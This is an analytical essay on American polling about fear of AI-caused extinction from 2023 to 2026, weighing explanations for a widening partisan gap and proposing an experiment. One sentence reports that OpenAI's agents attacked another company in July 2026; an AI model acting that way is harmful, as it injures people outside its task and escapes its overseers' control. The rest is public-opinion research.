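Americans as a whole were no more afraid of extinction from AI in spring 2026 than they had been three years earlier, although AI had become far more capable. YouGov has asked them nearly the same question since 2023, which is how concerned they are that AI might cause the end of the human race. The share who were "very" or "somewhat" concerned was 46% in April 2023, in a survey of 20,810 adults (YouGov, 2023), and 43% that November (YouGov, 2023). It had dropped to 37% by March 2025 and recovered to 43% by June (YouGov, 2025). In a survey that ended on 2 April 2026, it was 45% (YouGov, 2026).

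In the April 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The 4-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is well within the margin of error, which is about 10 points for groups of that size. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were 5 points more likely to be concerned than people who voted for Trump.

Much of the rise among liberals seems to have come between April and September 2026. In April, 52% of Harris voters were concerned, and most liberals had voted for Harris. The timing has to be inferred from Harris voters because YouGov broke down the April answers by party and by vote but not by ideology. The inference may not hold if liberals were already much more afraid than other Harris voters in April.

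Critics suspected that the first 2023 survey had frightened people into saying they were concerned, because it mentioned an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the question about extinction. YouGov therefore ran a second survey of 1,000 people within days. It mentioned the open letter later, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI alongside eight other threats, including nuclear war and asteroids. Again, 46% said they were concerned. The order of the questions seems to matter little for the public as a whole, though it could still affect one party more than the other.

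Whether a question names AI may matter more. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 people in February and early March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears extinction from AI should also fear it from a technology. Yet a month later, concern about AI was 6 points higher than this among Democrats and 11 points higher among Republicans. Similarly, in 2023, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. People seem to report more concern when they have something specific to picture. The 9-point partisan gap on "a technology" and the 4-point gap on AI may therefore reflect the same underlying opinions.

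Being concerned about a danger is also different from believing it will happen, since someone can think a house fire is unlikely and still be concerned about one. *Trump's base keeps shrinking*, a newsletter, reports a late May 2026 YouGov survey that asked whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In a poll from May and June, The Argument, an online magazine, found that about a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. The last step of the censorship explanation is about belief in the danger, which a question about concern measures only indirectly.

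The gap between young and old has also changed. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43% and 44%. The new gap between liberals and conservatives may not last either.

### Unease about AI in general

General unease about AI is a poor measure of fear of extinction, because the same people don't always feel both. In YouGov's second 2023 survey, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found the opposite pattern for AI's overall impact on the country. In summer 2026, 29% of frequent users expected it to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the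 past month.

Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in June 2025, whereas Republicans had been more concerned in earlier years. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The share of Republicans was about 13 points higher than that of Democrats in 2023, then fell by 9 points to 50% in 2025.

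Republicans' worry fell in this series, as the censorship explanation predicts. But the question covers everything from job losses to children's homework, so the fall doesn't show that Republicans came to doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. A Republican president who promoted AI had also taken office in the meantime. A separate Pew survey from March 2025 suggests that this affected trust. In that survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

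Republicans and Democrats may have held similar views in June 2025 only because their opinions were crossing as they moved in opposite directions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, so the national figure alone would not have shown the reversal. The change came before Trump's posts in September.

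Annenberg's surveys found at most a small difference between the parties in what they expected from AI overall. Their sample is one of the better ones because the centre recruits its panel at random instead of accepting volunteers, and they mostly interviewed the same people twice. In February and March 2026, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. In June and July, the figures were 41% and 36%. The gap went from 7 points to 5, and each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

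The gap was wider for some specific harms. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points for jobs and 9 points for both privacy and children's safety online. It was widest on the environment, the subject that already divided the parties most before AI. CBS News (2026) also found a large ideological split over jobs in May 2026, when 78% of liberals and 56% of conservatives thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

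Which party is more worried depends on the subject. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, 75% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were concerned about its effect on moral values. Democrats would be more worried in a poll about AI and the environment, but Republicans might well be more worried in one about AI and morality.

YouGov's April 2026 survey asked the same people about AI's effects on society and about extinction. It found that 51% of Democrats thought the effects on society would be negative, compared with 41% of Republicans. The parties differed by 10 points on that question and by 4 points on extinction. The difference between those gaps could be due to chance, but the survey doesn't support the idea that catastrophic risk divided the parties more than any other part of the AI debate.

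The size of the partisan gap also depends on how worried people must be to be counted as worried. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) calls AI relatively nonpartisan and reports that 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans considered it at least somewhat risky for society. That threshold is so low that people who meet it may still disagree sharply about how serious the risk is, and these figures don't measure that disagreement.

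### After Trump's posts

Surveys from late September show much wider gaps. In a YouGov poll of 1,401 registered voters, conducted for The Economist from 18 to 21 September (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is far too large to be chance in a sample that size.

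This gap is 7 points wider than the 17-point gap from earlier in the month, but that doesn't show that Trump's posts widened it, because the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure compares liberals with conservatives on extinction alone, and includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The later one compares Democrats with Republicans on any risk they might think of, and counts only the strongest answer. Democrats might also have moved more than Republicans, if they took the warnings more seriously once Trump had dismissed them. Measuring the effect of the posts would require a poll that asked similar people the same question shortly before and shortly after 14 September.

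The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed adults from 24 to 28 September. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half of Republicans held this view even though their president had called fear of AI a hoax and promised to win the race with China two weeks earlier.

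Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on the question closest to catastrophic risk. About eight in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more on other goals, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats giving more to the environment. Republicans may therefore have been less worried about speed because they saw more to lose by slowing down, even if they didn't think AI was safe. But the question about control was about what the government should do, and people can want a precaution against a danger they consider remote.

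Other polls from the same weeks found widespread fear among the public as a whole. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned.

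Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher than the 45% that YouGov found in April, and the September warnings probably account for some of the difference. But Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than a question about AI causing the end of the human race. News coverage exaggerated the alarm further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, and people can answer yes without being terrified.

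Quinnipiac also asked which possibility worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Both can lead to catastrophe, but when pollsters ask only about "AI risk", many people who say they are worried may be thinking of terrorists or hostile governments rather than a machine that escapes human control.

### Why two polls about speed don't add up to a trend

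In late May and early June 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was about 25 points instead of 5, with nearly all of the change among Republicans. The two polls differ in several ways that could produce much of this change. If the change were real, it would be the best evidence yet for the censorship explanation, or for the power of Trump's posts.

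YouGov asked whether AI was "advancing too quickly", and AP-NORC asked whether it was "developing too fast". People may take "advancing" to describe what the technology can do and "developing" to describe what companies are doing. A Republican who finds the technology unsettling but likes the companies' ambition could answer the two questions differently.

The answer options also differed. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", so almost everyone picked one. In YouGov's poll, the three answers add up to only 88% because many people were unsure. This difference probably doesn't explain the lower Republican figure. Only about 6% of YouGov's Republicans chose neither "too quickly" nor "about the right pace", so even if all of them had chosen "about the right pace", 66% would still have chosen "too quickly".

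The samples are more likely to be a problem. YouGov interviews volunteers, while NORC recruits its panel at random. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others, or have stronger opinions about it, and this could be more true of one party than the other. YouGov also limits the poll to citizens.

Pollsters define Republicans differently. Pew and Annenberg include independents who lean towards the party, which left 157 independents among the 1,320 people in Annenberg's summer survey. YouGov doesn't include them, and its April survey had 428 independents out of 1,099 people. In YouGov's poll on the speed of AI development, 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, a smaller share than in either party. Counting those who lean Republican as Republicans might have lowered YouGov's Republican figure from 66%.

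The two polls' results also differ by age. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the pace of AI than people aged 60 and over. In YouGov's poll, adults under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace was about right (28% to 18%). Young people could have changed their minds over the summer, but differences in samples or wording would explain the conflict just as well.

Even YouGov's own figures changed without an obvious cause. When asked a similar question on 9 to 11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast, and three weeks later the figure was 65%. Results also vary with the wording of the question. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% wanted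 companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

A similar problem affects questions about harm. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, but Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% did. The 14-point difference between the two surveys is therefore not evidence that pessimism rose over time.

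Republicans may still have changed their minds about speed over the summer. A fall of 16 points is large, and Republicans also gave less worried answers than Democrats in the Economist poll a few days earlier. But the size of any shift is unknown, and some of the 16-point fall probably comes from comparing different polls.

The table shows the main results. The gap is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, or the liberal figure minus the conservative one. Only rows with the same pollster and question can show a change over time. Even YouGov's three rows on extinction are hard to compare, because the breakdown switches from party to ideology.

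| Pollster and date | Answer counted | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Volunteer panel | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 points |
| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 1,099 citizens, volunteer panel | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| YouGov, published by 15 September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Volunteer panel | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 points |
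| Pew, 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Random panel | 46% | 59% | −13 points |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 5,023 adults, random panel | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 1,330 adults, random panel | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July 2026 | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 1,320 adults, random panel | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
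| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 1,604 citizens, volunteer panel | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Adults, random panel | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 points |
| The Economist/YouGov, 18 to 21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 1,401 registered voters, volunteer panel | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

Before September 2026, Democrats were at most 7 points more worried than Republicans on any question in the table. On all three September questions, the gap was at least 17 points. Democrats had probably become more worried relative to Republicans since the spring. The evidence isn't conclusive because the questions differ, but three differently worded questions are unlikely to have all exaggerated the gap in the same month. Only the rise in liberals' fear of extinction was measured by asking the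 same question before and after.

### Which party do voters trust with AI?

Although Democrats worried more about AI, voters did not trust their party more to handle it. In a New York Times and Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a statistical tie. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, points out that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and immigration, by 8 on the cost of living and by 10 on the deficit.

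If a party is unpopular overall but tied on one issue, it is doing relatively well on that issue. But the results varied widely by age and gender. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women. Rothschild also notes that both parties kept changing their positions on AI, which made it hard for voters to know what either would do. The poll came out the morning after Trump's posts, so it mostly reflects opinions from before them.

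AP-NORC's poll two weeks later found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so neither party owned the issue in Petrocik's terms. The poll also found that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. These findings are consistent with the earlier result, because a voter who has little confidence in either party can still name one when a pollster asks which is better.

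Americans trusted the AI companies even less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, who had given many of the September warnings. Since 73% were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival, at least 47% of Americans must have both distrusted these leaders and feared the danger. The censorship explanation depends on people doubting a danger because they distrust those who warn about it. With AI, distrust may instead increase fear, because people who distrust a company have more reason to fear what it is building. Quinnipiac's national figures can't show whether this is as true of Republicans as of Democrats.

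These opinions may have had little influence on how people voted. In The Argument's poll from May and June, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, although about a quarter thought it was likely to cause human extinction.

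## Is the link with censorship what drives the gap?

The link with censorship probably did not create the gap. Liberals became more afraid of AI while conservatives hardly changed, and much of this change seems to have happened after complaints about "woke AI" had been common for years. Resentment of speech rules may still have kept some conservatives from becoming more afraid, but no published survey or experiment seems to have tested this.

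For each of the four main rival explanations, the table shows whose views we would expect to have changed, when, and on which questions we would expect the widest gap.

| Explanation | Who moves | When | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with censorship | Republicans become less worried, especially those who resent speech rules | From 2023, as complaints about "woke AI" spread | Anything called "AI safety", and later the danger itself |
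| Cue from Trump | Republicans who like him and follow the news become less worried | After his "hoax" posts of 14 September 2026 | Whether the danger is real |
| Race with China and dislike of regulation | Few people, since Republicans already disliked regulation | Whenever slowing down has an obvious cost | Pauses and rules, much more than the danger |
| Democrats turn against an industry allied with Trump | Democrats become more worried | From 2025, when Trump returned to office and promoted AI | AI companies and AI harms of every kind |
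| New events and warnings | Both parties become more worried, but one more than the other | Soon after the events, especially in July and September 2026 | Loss of control and cyberattacks |

Several of these could be true at once. A Democrat might have come to dislike AI companies in 2025 and so taken the warnings of September 2026 more seriously.

### Did the gap open when the complaints were loudest?

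Complaints about "woke AI" were prominent from Andreessen's first essay in June 2023 to Trump's order in July 2025. Yet Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in general in June 2025, and in 2023 Republicans had been more concerned.

Polls about catastrophe show a similar pattern. Business Insider reported a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI posed risks to civilisation. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reported a late 2025 poll in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In April 2026, nine months after Trump's order, YouGov found a partisan gap of only 4 points on extinction.

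In a September 2026 Politico poll, reported by The Express Tribune, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The percentages were the same in 2023, but with the parties reversed. The match is partly a coincidence, because the questions differed and Trump's 2024 voters weren't all the same people as his 2020 voters.

The timing of the gap is another problem for the censorship explanation. Republicans had the most reason to fear censorship by AI regulators under Joe Biden, but conservatives were then at least as afraid of extinction as liberals were. The gap opened in 2026, when fear of censorship should have been a weaker reason for Republicans to dismiss the danger, because since January 2025 Trump had appointed the officials who would apply any federal rule.

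Supporters of the censorship explanation can reply that resentment takes time to change opinion. Republicans' distrust of news about global warming grew for about a decade before their concern fell. Their general concern about AI also dropped by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, when the complaints were loudest. A delayed effect is therefore possible, but if the explanation allows a delay of any length, the timing of the gap can hardly count against it.

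The partisan gap over regulating AI is older than the complaints linking AI to censorship. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Of the Democrats, 75% thought the government should regulate AI, compared with 43% of the Republicans. Yet in that survey and a second in 2023, the parties held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, so Republicans' lower support for regulation had not led them to doubt the risks.

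### Would conservatives have become more afraid too?

Between 2023 and 2026, conservatives' fear of AI stayed flat while liberals' fear rose. The simple form of the censorship explanation predicts that conservatives' fear would fall.

The best reply is that AI became much more capable in those years, so conservatives would have become more worried too if they had not associated AI safety with censorship. A flat average can hide such an effect. To illustrate with invented subgroup figures, suppose 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023, regardless of their views on content moderation. If worry then rose to 60% among the fifth who don't mind moderation and fell to 40% among the rest, the overall figure would be 44%, as in YouGov's latest survey.

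Testing the reply would require interviewing the same conservatives before and after the summer of 2026, and asking them what they thought of content moderation and whether they connected AI safety with it. If the reply is right, fear of AI rose among conservatives who don't resent speech rules and stayed flat or fell among those who do. The pollster would have to compare people with similar opinions of Trump and business regulation, because the conservatives who resent speech rules most may also like Trump most.

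No published survey seems to link people's views on moderation to their views on AI risk in this way. The closest studies measure other attitudes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to examine who wants to slow AI development or ban advanced AI. Support was higher among people who saw more risk and people who trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies. A similar analysis with a question about speech rules would be a good start.

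The reply fits other explanations just as well. Trump's enthusiasm for AI or the race with China could also have kept conservatives' fear from rising.

### Do Republicans dislike the word "safety"?

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether they prioritised safety or innovation in AI. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% chose innovation, compared with 80% and 10% among Democrats. If Republicans had come to hear "AI safety" as "censorship", we would expect them to dislike the word "safety" and fewer of them to choose it.

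The question didn't define "safety", so people answered based on whatever they associate with the word. That makes it a good test of whether the word has a bad reputation. Most Republicans evidently didn't associate it with something they oppose. But some may have been thinking of protecting children or preventing fraud, and support might be lower if the question offered an alternative such as "free speech".

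The published results of the September poll don't include the pollster's name. The sample description is almost identical to one in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, and both polls have exactly 1,007 respondents. AIPI may have commissioned the September poll, but other groups that use the same polling firm could publish similar tables. If an advocacy group commissioned the poll, it may have chosen questions it expected to produce answers that support its position.

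### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Trump's "hoax" posts came too late to explain the gap YouGov found between liberals and conservatives, but they could explain some of the wider gaps that pollsters found later in the month.

Two days after the posts, however, many Republicans didn't know where Trump stood. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure. When asked whether he prioritised innovation or safety more, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. In Zaller's model, people can't follow a cue they haven't received, and a majority of Republicans had apparently not noticed that Trump put innovation first. He may have confused them by also boasting that he had stopped AI companies from doing bad things.

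Republicans who did know his position often disagreed with it. Trump had promoted data centres for months before the posts, but UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), released the day of the posts, found that Republicans opposed one in their own community by 52% to 18%. His strongest supporters were the most receptive group, as one would expect if people follow a leader they like, but only 25% of them supported a nearby data centre and 42% opposed it. Trump may find it easier to change people's minds about extinction, which they can't observe, than about a building near their homes.

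Trump had also sent signals before September. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. The commentary *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the order "clarified the ideological alignments around AI" for the midterms. If voters had taken it as a cue about catastrophe, a partisan gap should have appeared by spring, but in April Republicans were nearly as worried about extinction as Democrats. The order seems more likely to have affected opinions on who should regulate AI.

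Many adults had no party they trusted on AI to follow in any case. In July 2026, 51% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about the same share of Democrats thought so of theirs.

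### How much does the race with China matter?

Someone can believe that AI may destroy humanity and still oppose slowing it down, if they think China would keep developing it anyway. If this concern explains the partisan gap, the gap should be wider on whether to pause or regulate AI than on how dangerous it is.

The Politico poll, which the London firm Public First conducted among 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, asked about both. Harris and Trump voters differed by 10 points on whether AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and by 14 points on a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported. The difference between those two gaps could easily be chance. Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk but 44% wanted a pause, so many of those who saw the risk must have opposed a pause or been unsure.

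When the poll also asked people to choose between safety and leadership, 43% overall said they would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, but its figures on the danger and the pause match The Express Tribune's. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular wanted to stay ahead. Neither report gives the size of the partisan gap on this choice, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement about a pause comes from fear of China.

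AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) supports the same explanation. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to growth and competing with China, and similar weight to human control. The parties also gave similar weight to technological innovation, so Republicans' greater tolerance for fast AI development doesn't seem to come from liking new technology more.

Many Republicans still support stricter AI rules when told the rules might weaken America's competitive position. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey that asked about stricter rules that might give up the American lead in AI. More Republicans supported such rules than opposed them, though Republicans were more opposed than other voters. In the company's March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority in every party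 preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

This explanation accounts well for the gap over policy but less well for the 17-point gap in fear of extinction, because a person can want to beat China without denying the danger. Solution aversion could connect the two gaps if Republicans doubted the danger because they disliked the economic cost of regulating business. The psychological process would be the same as in the censorship explanation, except that the disliked remedy would be business regulation instead of speech rules. A poll that shows only that Republicans dislike "AI regulation" can't distinguish between these two explanations.

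### Did Democrats turn against the industry?

Liberals account for nearly all of the change in fear of extinction, so explaining the gap requires explaining why their views changed. One possibility is that they came to see AI as Trump's project.

Opinions of AI companies split by party around the time Trump took office, promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. An Axios and Harris survey of corporate reputations, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of the companies in 2024. By May 2026, Democrats' views had become much less favourable and Republicans' more favourable. In August 2026, Rutgers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI would act in the public interest.

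If this explanation is right, Democrats should have become more pessimistic about AI in general, including on subjects unrelated to extinction. The wide gaps Annenberg found over the environment and jobs fit that prediction. They fit the censorship explanation poorly, because speech rules have no obvious connection to data centres' electricity use. But Democrats already cared more about the environment, so they might have worried about data centres under any president.

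Trust in government shows how much the president's party matters. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that, in surveys from February 2026, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats who trust neither AI companies nor the officials supervising them have good reason to be more afraid, even if their view of the technology hasn't changed.

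The timing fits less well, because Democrats had turned against the companies by May 2026, but much of the rise in liberals' fear of extinction seems to have come between April and September. Democrats can also dislike a company without believing that its product could kill everyone. They might equally conclude that the warnings are hype from executives who want to look important. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought the warnings were marketing, while about half thought the executives believed them.

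### Did events move liberals more?

OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, and leading executives asked for a slowdown in September. Liberals' fear rose at about the same time, which is the best evidence that these events contributed to the rise.

Events alone don't explain why conservatives' fear stayed flat, because Republicans have reacted strongly to AI news before. When Hatz and colleagues surveyed 504 local officials in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, support for regulating AI had risen from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The partisan gap had halved, from 32 points to 16. The share of all officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative had also risen, from 35% to 55%.

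A surprising advance in AI in 2023 was followed by a larger change among Republicans, while frightening news in 2026 was followed by a larger change among liberals. The comparison is imperfect, because local officials aren't typical voters and supporting regulation is different from fearing extinction, but it suggests that something between 2023 and 2026 changed how the two sides react to news about AI. Complaints about censorship spread in those years, but Trump returned to office and began to promote AI, which could also explain the change.

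The most plausible explanation is that the events of the summer frightened Democrats more because they already distrusted the companies and the administration, while Republicans had a president who told them that American AI was good for the country. This could explain the gap without the link to censorship, though that link may also be one reason why conservatives didn't react.

### Does the same gap appear in other countries?

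In most of the countries that Theocharis and colleagues studied, people on the right supported content moderation less than people on the left did. If disliking content moderation were enough to make people reject AI safety, the right should also support AI safety less than the left does in many countries.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that left-right ideology made no clear difference to people's general support for regulating AI or to their preference for putting safety ahead of innovation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were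 in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first.

Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. But the result on ideology combines all seven countries, and only 2,012 of the participants were American, so a left-right gap in the United States could have disappeared in the average. The study also had no question about extinction, and it came before the American gap widened.

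A German survey gives reason to doubt that the link with censorship drives the gap. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023 and found that political orientation influenced support for legal requirements on AI. The interviews took place in the same month as Andreessen's first essay, and well before Gemini's pictures or Trump's order on "woke AI". The political differences in Germany must therefore have had other causes, such as general attitudes to regulation.

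Neither study follows fear of extinction over time. The most useful comparison would come from repeating YouGov's question in countries such as Britain and Canada, where people saw the same news about AI in 2026 but Trump doesn't lead a party. If conservatives there became more afraid while American conservatives did not, something specific to American politics kept the Americans' fear from rising. The comparison couldn't show whether that was Trump or the dispute over censorship. If conservatives' fear didn't rise in any of these countries, neither would be a good explanation.

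### What experiments have tested so far

Polls can't separate causes that occur together, so the best test would be an experiment that changes one of them at a time. No published experiment seems to vary whether an AI safety rule also restricts speech, or which party supports the rule, and then measure whether people believe AI is dangerous.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closest to answering this question. Some participants read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, and others about Republican candidates doing so. The researchers also asked about a ban on developing powerful AI and about safety versus innovation. In one group of 1,477 people, who mostly liked the Republican Party and disliked the Democrats, about 41% wanted to stop the development and use of powerful AI immediately. But the experiment varied which party had misused AI, so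 it tests reactions to a party's bad behaviour, not to its support for a safety rule.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The experiment measured their beliefs about AI's economic effects, the policies they wanted and whether they signed online petitions. The paper's subtitle gives its conclusion, that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". If that also holds for catastrophic risk, politicising AI might discourage people from acting without changing how much they fear it. But the study is about AI's economic effects, and it describes AI as an issue that had not yet strongly polarised these countries.

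Beliefs about AI's economic effects may already be more partisan in North America. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, who found that these beliefs tend to follow existing political divisions. They warn that politicians could easily exploit this. A party could therefore win its voters over to a position on AI by talking about jobs and growth, without mentioning speech.

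In a newer experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, participants say what consequences they expect from AI and are then randomly assigned to think about different parts of their identity, such as their economic position. They then divide $100 between four organisations and give their views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The study is registered to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026, so it may also capture changes that followed Trump's posts. Its listed outcomes don't include speech rules or extinction.

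Some polls mention parties or politicians but can't isolate their effect. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) asked whether Democratic leaders should block a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI or work with the Trump administration on a compromise. Nobody saw the same plan without the party names. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Andreessen. The three men said different things, so voters may have been judging the arguments, the speakers or both.

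### An experiment that could separate the causes

A direct test would show participants the same safety rule, such as one requiring companies to test whether their most powerful models can help with biological weapons or show signs of escaping human control. Half would read a version that also bars chatbots from producing misinformation or hate speech. Within each half, a third would read that Democrats support the rule, a third that Republicans do, and a third would read nothing about parties. A separate group would read about the danger but not about any rule.

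Everyone would then say whether they support the rule, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and how much they trust the people who warn about one. The table shows what each explanation predicts for Republicans.

| If the main cause is | Effect of adding the speech provision | Effect of adding Democratic support | Compared with reading about no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with censorship | Less support for the rule and less belief in the danger | Little | Belief falls mainly when the rule restricts speech |
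| Party cues | Little | Less support and less belief | Belief falls mainly when Democrats support the rule |
| Dislike of regulation | Little | Little | Belief falls with every version of the rule |

A drop in support alone would not be enough for the censorship explanation, which also needs belief in the danger to fall.

Participants should also describe the rule afterwards in their own words, because in Cohen's experiment a party's position changed what people thought a policy involved. If Republicans describe the plain rule as censorship after reading that Democrats support it, the party division is producing the confusion. If Republicans who saw no party label also describe it as censorship, the confusion doesn't depend on a party cue.

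The experiment would have to be large. Suppose about half of Republicans believe in the danger and the speech provision lowers that share by 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of Republicans needed in each of the two groups is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The researchers would need about 3,140 Republicans to detect the effect averaged over the party labels, and three times as many to detect it separately under each label. If the effect were 10 points, they would need only a quarter as many in either case.

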